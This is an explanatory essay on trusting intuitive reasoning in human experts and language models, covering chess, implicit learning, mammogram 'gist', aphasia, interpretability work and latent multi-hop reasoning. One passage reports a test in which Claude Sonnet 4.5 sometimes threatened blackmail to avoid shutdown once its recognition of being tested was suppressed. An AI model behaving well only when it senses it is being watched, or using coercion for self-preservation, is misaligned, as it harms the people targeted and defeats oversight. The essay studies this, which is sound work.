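# Can Intuitive Reasoning Be Trusted When Its Steps Cannot Be Put into Words?

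## What does it mean to reach an answer without being able to say how?

Intuitive reasoning means reaching a conclusion quickly, without working through steps in words. In verbal reasoning, the reasoner puts the steps into words, whether silently, aloud or in writing. People use both, and so do language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which can answer a question outright or write out their working first. Intuitive answers are often right, but psychologists and philosophers have long asked how far to rely on them when people cannot say how they reached them, and AI researchers now ask the same about language models.

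Viswanathan Anand, five times world chess champion, is a good human example. He told the economist Tyler Cowen on Conversations with Tyler (2023) that around 1991 he very often found the correct move, but "if you pin me as to why, I didn't really know." Magnus Carlsen, who took the title from Anand in 2013, has described much the same thing. According to *All the right moves* (Wheatley, 2014), he might spend half an hour on a move, but he usually knew after ten seconds what he would play and spent the rest of the time double-checking. Often he could not explain the move except that it felt right, and he thought that feeling was correct more often than not.

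In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic, the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin" without writing down any steps. A person new to the question would need two, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Inside the model, the researchers found a pattern of activity that stood for Texas. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the answer depended on the middle step and was not simply memorised. They also found a shortcut running alongside, straight from Dallas to Austin, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they try. The example therefore shows that such hidden steps exist, but not how common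 they are.

### Fast or slow, wordless or verbal

In *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), Herbert Simon gave a definition of intuition that is still useful: a performance that is fast and for which the expert cannot describe in detail the process behind the answer. *Hunches that matter*, an article on intuition in medicine, quotes a similar later definition of intuition as a process that is fast and inaccessible to consciousness. Speed and the inability to describe the process occur together so often that they are easy to mistake for a single property.

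Dual-process theory, the best-known psychological account of the matter, has encouraged this. According to the theory, human thinking is either quick and intuitive or slow and deliberate. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made the labels "System 1" and "System 2" famous. Popular versions of the theory add many further traits, describing System 1 as unconscious, automatic and prone to bias, and System 2 as conscious, controlled and correct.

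Two of the theory's leading defenders no longer accept that list. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) distinguish Type 1 from Type 2 processes by only a few defining features. Type 2 processes draw heavily on working memory, which holds the information people are thinking about, and allow "cognitive decoupling", roughly the ability to suppose something without believing it. Type 1 processes run on their own once triggered and make no such demand on working memory. Evans and Stanovich treat other features, including speed and consciousness, as typical but not defining. They consider it a fallacy to infer Type 1 processing from a fast answer, and they note that both types can have conscious and nonconscious aspects. On their account, Type 1 processing produces a default answer that Type 2 processing may or may not revise, which fits Carlsen's ten seconds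 and half-hour of checking fairly well.

Experiments have further weakened the link between speed and type. *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reviews studies in which people solved reasoning problems under time pressure or while doing a second task. They gave the answers that psychologists had credited to slow analysis only slightly less often. When people answered at once and could then reconsider, most of those who ended with the analytic answer had given it the first time. The psychologists Keren and Schul, whose objections to the theory *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) summarises, go further. They argue that tests do not support the supposed clusters of traits, and that a process can be fast yet deliberate, or slow yet automatic.

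It is therefore safer to ask separately how long a piece of reasoning took and whether its steps passed through words. Anand's thinking in a 2013 game against Levon Aronian was slow but partly wordless. He spent 25 minutes on a single move, trying to recall his preparation. An image of a knight on a particular square flashed into his head, but he could not connect it to anything, and he eventually settled on the right bishop move by elimination. A language model's reasoning can be verbal and, by human standards, very fast, as when it writes a page of explicit working in a few seconds.

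AI researchers have borrowed the psychologists' labels without always separating the two questions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a usage in which a model that answers directly does System 1 thinking and one that works step by step does System 2 thinking. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) applies the System 1 label to a newer kind of system, the "decision model", which reads a situation and outputs a choice and a probability for each option, but no text. The labels here depend on whether the system writes anything down. Researchers can use them without testing for working memory or decoupling, so the shared name is not enough to show that findings about human System 1 apply to machines.

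### What happens inside a language model

A neural network is a computer program that consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights. Instead of writing its rules, developers run a training procedure that feeds the network examples and changes the weights a little at a time until its outputs improve. A language model trains on text, and its basic task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Claude 3.5 Haiku learned in training to name the capital of the state a city is in, without being programmed to, and its developers had to investigate how it does this.

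Take the Dallas sentence again. The model splits it into tokens and turns each one into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a series of stages, or layers. Each layer does two jobs: it moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector at the last word can take up something from "capital" and from "Dallas", and it processes the vector at each position by itself. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, the vector at the first layer encodes little more than which token stands there. By the last layer the model can read its prediction straight off:

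$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U \, \text{norm}(h_{\text{final}}))$$

Here $h_{\text{final}}$ is the final vector at the last position, and $\text{norm}$ rescales it. The matrix $W_U$, which is the same for every input, converts the rescaled vector into one score for each token in the model's vocabulary, and $\text{softmax}$ turns the scores into probabilities. For this sentence, "Austin" has the highest probability.

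A forward pass is one complete run through the layers, and it produces one token. To produce a longer text, the model adds that token to the input and runs again. The numbers it computes during a pass are its activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations are computed anew for each input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain, and like neural activity they are hard to read. The "Texas" that Lindsey and colleagues replaced was a pattern in the activations.

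A forward pass has a limited number of layers, which limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. The journalist Shakeel Hashim explains in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (2026) that developers get round this by having the model write intermediate results as text, which becomes part of the input for later passes, much as a person jots down working in a long sum. Hashim credits this written working, called the chain of thought, with most of the advances in AI reasoning of the previous two years. Latent reasoning is computation that takes several steps within the activations without writing them down. The Dallas answer is a very short example, and some newer designs allow more steps by running some layers several times before producing any text, a technique called recurrent depth.

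Even when a model writes out a chain of thought, its reasoning depends on many computations that are never put into words, because each token comes from a separate forward pass whose inner steps do not appear in the text. Simon thought that people combine intuition and analysis in a similar way, and he saw no conflict between the two. A chess master looks far ahead in a tournament game but relies almost entirely on recognition when playing many weaker opponents at once, and plays only slightly worse.

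### Process, report and justification

The process by which a reasoner reaches an answer, the reasoner's report of that process, and any justification for believing the answer are three different things. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what happens when Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. Its process consists of two parallel computations, one for the rough size of the total and the other for its exact last digit, which together give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it reported using the method children learn at school, adding the columns and carrying the one. That report is wrong about the process, but the answer is still justified because anyone can do the sum on paper and see that 95 is correct.

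Most confusion about intuition comes from failing to distinguish between knowing how an answer was reached, being able to explain it, and having good reason to trust it. A fluent explanation may seem to describe the actual process when it was put together afterwards from general knowledge. Anthropic suspects this happened when the model it studied explained its arithmetic, since the model learned to explain arithmetic from human writing but had to find its own way of doing it. The opposite mistake is to conclude that an answer has no basis because the explanation is bad or missing. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein judge a professional's intuition by whether the environment is predictable enough to learn and whether the person has had a proper chance to learn it. An outsider can check both, and neither has much to do with what the professional can say. Even full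 knowledge of a process doesn't justify its results, since an astrologer can state every step of a horoscope.

"Cannot say how" also covers more than one situation. Claude left Texas out of its answer, but nothing suggests that it would have struggled to name the state if asked. Anand tried to give his reasons and failed. With the sum, the model readily gave an account, but it was false. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) offers some evidence that this difference exists inside Claude. It identifies a small set of activation patterns, called the J-space, that Claude can report on when asked, while most of its other processing is much less open to report. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, Claude answers "8" without mentioning spiders. The pattern for "spider" still appears in the J-space, where Claude can report on it, and replacing it with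 "ant" changes the answer to 6. But the J-space makes up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, so much of what produces an answer lies outside it.

### Four things that "trusted" can mean

Someone who asks whether intuitive reasoning can be trusted may be asking any of four questions, and good evidence on one can be nearly useless for answering another.

1. Is the answer usually right? This is plain accuracy, and Carlsen's "more often than not" is a rough estimate of it. Anyone who can find out the correct answers can measure it by counting.

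2. Does the reasoner know when it may be wrong? A reasoner who is right nine times in ten, but equally sure every time, gives no help in spotting the tenth. The technical term is calibration, the match between how confident a reasoner is and how often it is right. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) presents estimates of a model's uncertainty as a way to tell users how much weight a prediction deserves and when to ignore it. In people the feeling of confidence is a poor substitute, since Kahneman and Klein conclude that it does not reliably indicate accuracy. Claude has a crude mechanism of this sort. By default it declines to answer, and a "known entity" signal switches the refusal off for a familiar name such as the basketball player Michael Jordan. When Anthropic switched the signal on for an unknown "Michael Batkin", the model asserted that he plays chess. The same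 misfire can happen naturally, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person.

3. Will it stay right in new conditions? A teacher who grades essays by their length may agree with careful markers for years, until the students find out and start padding. Length was a shortcut, a cue that predicted the right answer in the cases seen so far but had no stable link to it. Past accuracy cannot expose a shortcut as long as the cases stay the same.

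4. Does it serve no hidden aim? A financial adviser on commission may be accurate, candid about doubt and steady in all markets, and still steer clients wrong on the one product that pays the adviser. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) puts the difficulty in general terms: to judge someone trustworthy one has to work out what motivates them, and nobody can observe that directly. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovered both an executive's affair and the same executive's plan to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail. Its activations, however, contained patterns for "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers turned those patterns off, it threatened blackmail some of the time. The clean record had depended at least partly on signs that the situation was staged.

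*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of warranted trust in an AI system. Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the system's true reasoning and to find that it matches what good reasoning on the task should look like. Extrinsic trust comes from outside signs, such as test results. When nobody can state the steps, intrinsic trust is impossible unless someone recovers them by other means. Even then, only people equipped to judge the steps can gain it, so a layperson gains no intrinsic trust in a specialist's method, however simple the explanation. Outside signs can settle a good deal about accuracy and calibration, because both can be measured by counting results. They are weaker evidence of how a reasoner will perform in new conditions, and weakest on hidden aims, since a reasoner with something to hide may behave well while it is being tested.

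## Why can people often not state the steps behind a right answer?

Someone who cannot explain a right answer may have practised until they could recognise it without reasoning. They may also have learned a pattern without ever forming a rule, may be weighing more small cues than anyone could list in conversation, or may be thinking in something other than words. Several of these can be true at once, and an outsider's chance of recovering the missing steps differs greatly between them.

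### Practice turns reasoning into recognition

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot tried to find out what chess masters do that weaker players don't. *Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) reports that he found no large difference in how deeply players searched or how many moves they considered, though masters may have considered fewer. Masters considered good moves, while weaker players spent much of their time working out the consequences of bad ones.

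He did find a difference in memory. Masters who saw a position from a real game for five seconds could set it up again almost perfectly, while players below master level did much worse. When the same number of pieces were placed at random, the masters did no better than anyone else, so they did not have better memories in general.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After looking at a middle-game position of about 25 pieces for five seconds, the master put about 16 of them on the right squares, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed randomly, skill made no difference, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

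The researchers' explanation is that strong players see the board in chunks, familiar groups of pieces that each take up one place in short-term memory. Masters can hold only a few chunks at once, like everyone else, but their chunks contain more pieces. The researchers timed players as they placed the pieces, to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Players tended to put down several pieces in quick succession and then pause for two seconds or more. The pieces placed between pauses usually defended each other, stood side by side or had the same colour. More than three-quarters of the master's chunks were of three stock types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

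Masters may start their search in the right place because good moves come to mind along with familiar patterns. A beginner may have to work out that a pawn is free to take because the knight defending it is pinned, while a master just sees that the pawn is weak. Chase and Simon argued that years of practice turn slow, conscious deduction into fast, unconscious perception. They thought this perception was too quick for players to describe accurately, which is one reason they relied on timing rather than on what the players said.

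The experiment supports only part of that account. It had one master, and it tested memory, not the choice of moves. It also compared three people at different levels and did not follow anyone through years of practice, so the change from deduction to perception is an inference. Gobet and Simon (1996) corrected the result for random boards, showing in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* that strong players keep some advantage there, though a much smaller one. This does little damage to the theory, since a random board will contain a few familiar groups by accident.

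Experts can still state some of their reasons after practice. A chess master who sees a weak pawn can usually point to the pinned knight when asked, and can check the move by calculating. But the master cannot explain how they recognized the weakness, much as a fluent reader cannot explain how they understood a printed word.

### Learning a pattern without learning its rule

A chess master may once have learned some of the rules in words, but most native speakers of English never learned a rule about the order of adjectives and could not state one. They still know that "a lovely little old house" sounds right and "an old little lovely house" does not.

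Arthur Reber studied this kind of learning in the laboratory in 1967 and coined the term "implicit learning". He made up an artificial grammar, a small set of rules for which letters may follow which, and had people memorise strings of letters that obeyed it. He told them only afterwards that the strings followed rules. They then judged whether new strings obeyed the rules and did better than chance, but they could not say what the rules were. Reber concluded that they had learned the abstract structure of the grammar unconsciously.

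Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, doubted that experiments had shown knowledge to be unconscious. They argued that experimenters must meet two conditions before calling knowledge unconscious. Experimenters must ask about the information people actually used, which may not be the rule the experimenters had in mind. The questions must also be sensitive enough to detect everything people consciously know, including what they hold with little confidence.

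Suppose that in an artificial grammar the letter X may follow T but never V. A person who has only noticed that TX looks familiar and VX looks odd will sort many new strings correctly. This person cannot state the grammar's rules when asked, but may do well if asked which pairs of letters look familiar. The knowledge was conscious all along, but it consisted of fragments, and the experimenter asked for a rule.

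Something similar probably happened in an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues. A target kept appearing in one of four quarters of a screen, and people pressed a key to indicate the quarter. On every seventh trial, its position depended on where it had been on trials one, three, four and six. Over thousands of trials people got faster at the seventh, and they slowed down when the rule changed, yet nobody could state any part of the rule to the researchers' satisfaction. Shanks and St. John point out that the sixth trial alone provided a good deal of information about the seventh. If the target was in the first quarter on trial six, it was twice as likely to appear next in two of the quarters as in the other two. People could have become faster by learning such partial patterns, which Lewicki's team would not have counted as awareness even if someone had reported them.

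A small change in a task can make the difference between a rule people can state and one they cannot. Hayes and Broadbent asked people to make a simulated "person" friendly by choosing how to behave towards it, on a scale of twelve attitudes from very unfriendly to loving. In one version the reply depended on what the player had just done. In the other it depended on the move before:

$$O_t = I_{t-1} - 2 + r$$

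Here $O_t$ is the simulated person's attitude on trial $t$, $I_{t-1}$ is the player's attitude one trial earlier, and $r$ is a random adjustment of −1, 0 or 1. People learned to handle both versions, but they described the immediate rule very accurately and the delayed one very poorly. Hayes and Broadbent also reported that a distracting second task affected the two kinds of learning in opposite ways. This would have been strong evidence for two separate learning systems, but Green and Shanks could not reproduce the result.

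The argument has never quite ended, partly because one side has to prove a negative. As Reber (2013), a different psychologist with the same surname, observes, researchers have defined this kind of memory by an absence, such as a lack of awareness, and critics can always suggest that a better question would have found some awareness. Shanks and St. John make a strong case against unconscious rules in the experiments they examine, but the people in those experiments still can't explain their answers. On this account, the reason may be that they have no rule to state, only a stock of familiar pieces, some of which a patient questioner could draw out. Someone who relies on familiar pairs will also make mistakes in new conditions, accepting a string that combines legal pairs in an illegal way.

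### Many weak cues at once

Some judgments are hard to explain even when the person could name every cue, because no single cue carries much of the weight. Suppose an experienced dealer is looking at a painting of a kind in which one in eleven is a forgery. The odds of forgery are then 1 to 10. The dealer notices ten slight oddities, in the varnish, the nails, the signature and so on. Each is 1.5 times as common in forgeries as in genuine paintings, and they are independent, so that within either group one oddity makes another no more likely. By Bayes' rule, each cue multiplies the odds by 1.5:

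$$\text{odds after } n \text{ cues} = \frac{1}{10} \times 1.5^{\,n}$$

To turn odds into a probability, divide them by one plus the odds. Ten cues give odds of about 5.8 to 1, or 85%.

| Cues counted | Odds of forgery | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 1 | 0.15 | 13% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 25% |
| 5 | 0.76 | 43% |
| 9 | 3.8 | 79% |
| 10 | 5.8 | 85% |

A customer asks why the painting is a fake, and the dealer mentions the three oddities that come to mind. On those three alone, the painting is still three times as likely to be genuine as fake, so the customer is right to find the explanation weak, but that doesn't mean the judgment is weak. The dealer may be puzzled too, because removing any one cue lowers the probability of a fake only from 85% to 79%, so the verdict doesn't seem to depend on any particular cue. Under pressure to give a proper reason, people may claim that one cue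 was decisive when it wasn't, which makes the explanation false as well as incomplete.

Such a judgment can go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. By the same arithmetic, if the ten oddities are really five, each noticed in two forms, the evidence supports only 43% confidence, but a dealer who counts all ten will still feel 85% sure. Nobody can check for this double counting without knowing what the cues are.

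### Half a second with a mammogram

Radiologists often say that a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) looked bad before they had found anything wrong in it. *A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) tested such hunches in four experiments with 49 specialists in breast imaging. The researchers used 120 cases, half with cancer, and chose subtle abnormalities. Each image appeared for half a second before a blank outline of the breast replaced it. The radiologist then clicked on the most likely location of an abnormality and rated, from 0 to 100, how normal the image had looked.

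The researchers scored the ratings with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), which takes account of false alarms as well as hits:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of abnormal images that a radiologist calls abnormal, the false-alarm rate is the share of normal images they call abnormal, and $z$ converts each share into standard deviations. Pure guessing gives a d′ of zero. For images of a single breast, Evans and colleagues found an average d′ of 1.16. At that level, a radiologist who leaned towards neither answer would judge about 72% of images correctly. *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in ‘Blink of an Eye’* (2016), an article in the hospital newsletter BWH Bulletin, gives a similar figure of about 75%. Yet when the radiologists had to point to the abnormality, they did no better than chance.

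Most surprisingly, radiologists could still tell women with cancer in one breast from healthy women using images of the opposite breast, which had no visible cancer. They were about 62% correct, with a d′ of 0.59, so they were responding to something other than the tumour.

The signal the radiologists picked up seems to be in the fine texture of the tissue. When the researchers filtered the images, the radiologists had a d′ of 0.97 with fine detail alone, nearly as good as with the full picture, but only 0.26 with coarse structure alone. They did not need to compare the left and right breasts, since they managed with one. Dense tissue did not seem to explain their ratings either, because the ratings were almost unrelated to density scores from other radiologists.

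It also seems to be spread out, as in the dealer's case. In the last experiment, radiologists saw patches about an eighth of a breast in size. Patches without any tumour, from either breast of a woman with cancer, gave a d′ of only 0.33 to 0.40. Eight independent signals of equal strength combine to $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, times the d′ of one, so the whole breast should give a d′ of roughly 1, close to what the radiologists achieved with whole images. Evans and colleagues note that the radiologists did, if anything, slightly worse than this calculation predicts, which suggests that the patches carry some of the same information.

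Later work supports the finding but shows that the effect is modest. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs* (2018), showed 23 radiologists mammograms from women who later developed cancer. The mammograms had passed as normal, but the researchers still found traces of the signal in them. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (2021), Raat, Farr and colleagues found that radiologists did better than untrained observers, so the skill comes with experience. Unlimited viewing time gave no consistent advantage over half a second. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (2023), 39 radiologists rated the same images twice. Only 13 were consistent enough between their own two ratings to meet the usual minimum standard, and agreement between radiologists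 was poor.

A radiologist's half-second impression contains real information that the radiologist cannot locate or explain, but acting on it alone would be a mistake, and no one proposes diagnosing cancer that way. Only about three in every thousand women screened have breast cancer. If radiologists recalled women on an impression that was 72% accurate, about eight in every thousand women recalled would have the disease. Evans and colleagues call the signal "nowhere near definitive" by itself.

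### Thinking without language

In the cases so far, the missing steps were hard to find, hard to list or never formulated. There is also evidence that some reasoning does not use language at all. Much of this evidence comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke.

Varley, Klessinger and colleagues (2005), in *Agrammatic but numerate*, studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. Together the men named only one picture aloud in 180 attempts. They understood many single words, but they could not use grammar to tell "The man killed the lion" from "The lion killed the man", and scored no better than chance when matching such sentences to pictures. Subtraction also depends on order, as in 59 − 13 and 13 − 59, yet the men got 40, 35 and 37 out of 40 such problems right. They also solved most problems with nested brackets,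 where working from left to right gives the wrong answer. Two of the three had trouble with number words as well, so they were probably not doing the sums in words. One of those two was noticeably weaker at multiplication and division.

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) reviews brain scans of healthy people alongside cases of people with impaired language or reasoning. A connected set of brain areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, responds whenever people understand or produce language, whether spoken, written or signed. These areas respond very little while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes, which rely on other areas. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason about causes, plan, and follow what another person thinks, while some people with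 impaired reasoning still use language fluently. The researchers conclude that language is not necessary for any form of thought tested so far.

Duricy, Durisko and Fiez (2025), in *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy*, found a less clear-cut result in 104 stroke survivors. The severity of aphasia was not significantly related to how well people judged which of two clouds had more dots. But people with more severe aphasia had worse exact number skills, and damage to language areas was associated with poor scores. They suggest that their results differ from those of the opposing studies because they tested simple arithmetic facts and number words, while those studies used longer calculations. That seems right, and it somewhat weakens their challenge. Two of their four exact tests required people to understand spoken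 numbers, which aphasia would impair even if arithmetic itself were intact. A correlation across a hundred patients also cannot refute the evidence from the three men who calculated without grammar, but it does suggest that most people use words for some of their arithmetic, whether or not they have to.

Watumull gives a more radical reply in *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, arguing that language creates thoughts and serves mainly for communicating with oneself. The paper draws on aesthetics and linguistic theory but does not explain the clinical cases. Child development poses a stronger challenge to Fedorenko and colleagues, who accept that deaf children who grow up without a sign language are slower to develop some kinds of reasoning. Language may help people build abilities that they can later use without it.

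Reasoning done without language can still have steps that people can state. Varley and colleagues let the three men write down intermediate results in digits, so anyone who can read arithmetic could have followed their working. If healthy people also think largely outside the brain's language areas, they have to translate their thoughts into words to explain them. This is easy for a sum but harder for something like the image of a knight that flashed into Anand's head.

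### What "cannot be stated" can mean

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave this subject its motto in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." He pointed out that people can pick out a familiar face among thousands but usually cannot say how. He also knew that they can convey more with help. Police artists used to show witnesses a large collection of noses, mouths and eyes. By choosing among these, witnesses could put together a good likeness of a face they lacked the words to describe.

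Radiologists may be unable to describe what they notice at first glance because they lack the words for it. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists’ first impression* (2023) reports that software measurements of the texture of whole mammograms can predict radiologists' first impressions. Radiologists have no everyday words for these measurements, but the measurements can be written down. This does not prove that radiologists' brains use the same features, but it makes it unlikely that the signal is beyond description.

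Another obstacle is length. A chess master is commonly estimated to have stored about 50,000 chunks, which a computer could easily hold but no master could recite and no listener could take in. The dealer could write all ten cues and their weights on a postcard, but does not know them. Chess players also cannot observe how they recognise a position, and Chase and Simon learned something about it only by timing them. Whether other people can learn to use what researchers recover is a separate question. The traditional test case is chick sexers, who sort newly hatched chicks into male and female at a glance.

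None of this evidence shows that the steps behind a right answer are impossible to state in principle. Polanyi thought that something would always remain unstated. A witness who picks the right nose from a set of pictures cannot say how they matched the picture to their memory, and if someone explained how, applying the explanation would take a further skill. Polanyi was probably right, but the same is true of every explanation. A mathematician checking a written proof has to recognise the symbols and see that each line follows from the last, and cannot fully say how. If a judgment were untrustworthy whenever part of it could not be put into words, the proof would be untrustworthy too.

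## How much can AI systems work out without writing their steps down?

A transformer, the standard design for language models, must produce a token at the end of each forward pass, however far its computation has got. It can't think in silence for half an hour, as a chess player can when the right move isn't clear. How much it can work out before writing something down depends on how many layers it has and how well it has learned to use them in training.

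### Why the number of layers sets a limit

During a forward pass, information moves up from each layer to the next and across from earlier words to later ones, but never from a late layer back to an early one. Suppose a model working on the Dallas question reached "Texas" only near the top, above the layers that hold facts about state capitals. It could not send "Texas" back down to those layers and would have to guess. But if it wrote "Dallas is in Texas", the word "Texas" would enter the next pass at the bottom, and every layer could work on it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) explains that writing is the only route from late layers to early ones in a standard transformer. A chain of thought a thousand tokens long gives the model a thousand passes, each able to build on the last.

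The limit applies only to steps that have to happen in order. A transformer does a huge number of calculations at the same time, which shortens many long tasks. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one. Other tasks probably have no such shortcut. Complexity theorists think one of them is planning a series of actions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. Their results describe what happens as problems grow very large, so they don't show how many steps a particular model can manage.

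Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed measuring this limit by opaque serial depth, the longest chain of elementary operations a system can carry out without passing through anything people can read. Each operation combines at most two numbers, so adding eight numbers has a depth of three. They calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and at most 11,662 for Gemma 3 27B, which is about 27 times larger.

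Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

$$\text{depth} \approx L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

$L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the vectors, $S$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $\lceil\ \rceil$ means rounding up. If a model had 100 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, and the text had 131,072 tokens, the two logarithms would be 13 and 17, so the depth would be 100 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 8,600. Some changes to the design would affect that figure much more than others.

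| Change to the imaginary model | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| None | 8,600 |
| Text twice as long | 8,700 |
| Vectors twice as long | 9,000 |
| All layers run twice for each token | 17,200 |
| 1,000 passes in a row with no readable text between them | 8,600,000 |

Adding layers also increases depth, but Sheffield and colleagues found that the depth of open models has grown only slowly in recent years. No open model that reasons in ordinary text has a depth above 17,000.

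The researchers acknowledge that the measure has weaknesses. It gives one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a misleadingly high figure because long chains of trivial calculations count as much as substantial ones. It also treats written reasoning as readable if the model first learned to write from human text, even if later training has garbled what it writes. A model with a low depth has to write down long reasoning, but people may not be able to follow it.

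A limit on steps also doesn't put the same limit on how hard a question the model can answer, because training can replace steps with recognition. For example, in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues used Stockfish, a chess program that looks many moves ahead, to score the available moves in positions from ten million games. They then trained a transformer to predict those scores. The network played whichever move it predicted would score highest, without examining any replies, and reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. Stockfish had done the searching beforehand, and the network had learned to recognise the results, much as Chase and Simon thought chess masters come to perceive what they once had to deduce.

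### What models solve when they must answer at once

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave language models 907 problems from school mathematics competitions and made them reply with only a number. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, solved 45% of them, while the older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku solved about 10%. When Opus 4.5 could reason in writing first, it solved 90.6%.

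Opus 4.5 scored higher, at 51%, when Greenblatt repeated the problem five times in the prompt or followed it with the numbers from 1 to 300. Neither addition contains new information, so the improvement probably comes from the extra tokens, each of which gives the model another position at which to calculate. The extra tokens add no layers, so they hardly lengthen the longest chain of steps the model can carry out, but they let it do more calculations in parallel. Greenblatt could not tell whether they help with anything besides arithmetic.

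With the repeats, Opus 4.5 correctly worked out the number of ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). It failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight). It solved about half the problems that would take a strong American high-school competitor three to four minutes. That figure is rough because Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to estimate the times instead of timing students.

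A model may also remember the answer to a problem it saw in training. Greenblatt rejected several better-known collections of problems for this reason. Opus 4.5 scored 80 to 90% on them without written reasoning, and did as well on the hard problems as on the easy ones, as would be expected if it had memorised the answers. In the set he kept, scores were lower on harder problems. He also generated random arithmetic problems that no model is likely to have seen before, with five to seven operations each, such as (77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68)), where // means division rounded down. Opus 4.5 got 46% of them right, or 60% with repeats, so at least some of its ability is real calculation.

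Questions that link several facts test the number of steps more directly. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, Greenblatt asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for the state flower of the nth US state to join the union, where n is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. This takes three "hops", or facts looked up one after another. Gemini answered correctly without writing down any steps. It failed when the question used the atomic number of nickel instead of Pushkin's age. That number is 28, the 28th state was Texas, and its flower is the bluebonnet.

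| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model did about as badly as guessing on four-hop questions. If each hop had the same independent chance of going wrong, a model that got 60% of two-hop questions right should get about 46% of three-hop questions and 36% of four-hop questions right. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell faster than that, as one would expect if it was running out of layers. But in another test, Greenblatt put tables of the relevant facts into the prompt, so Claude Opus 4.5 only had to match entries. With repeats, it answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly, and more than three-quarters of the four-hop questions. So four steps in a row are possible, and much of the difficulty seems to come from recalling facts along the way.

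How a model learned its facts also matters. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports experiments that trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, so that no answer could come from memory. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one, but not two invented facts. A model may have learned two facts and still fail to combine them unless it can write the first one down.

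Greenblatt's Gemini scores are less certain than his others because Google does not let users switch off that model's reasoning. He used a workaround and marked any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong, but he thinks there is a small chance that the model still did some hidden reasoning. The upward trend does not depend on Gemini alone, however. In January 2023 Leo Gao predicted that models would keep struggling to combine facts without written reasoning. One of his test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death. Three years later both Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 168 in all 128 attempts.

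Over roughly the same years, the depth of open models hardly changed. Companies keep the depth of their closed models secret, so outsiders can't make the comparison properly, but the most likely explanation is that models have learned to do more with the layers they have. Developers can train for this directly, by teaching a model to do in a single pass what used to take several written steps. Sheffield and colleagues note that such training doesn't increase depth. Their measure describes the most that a design allows, so a model's actual ability can rise for years while the measure stays the same.

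### Two ways to reason without text

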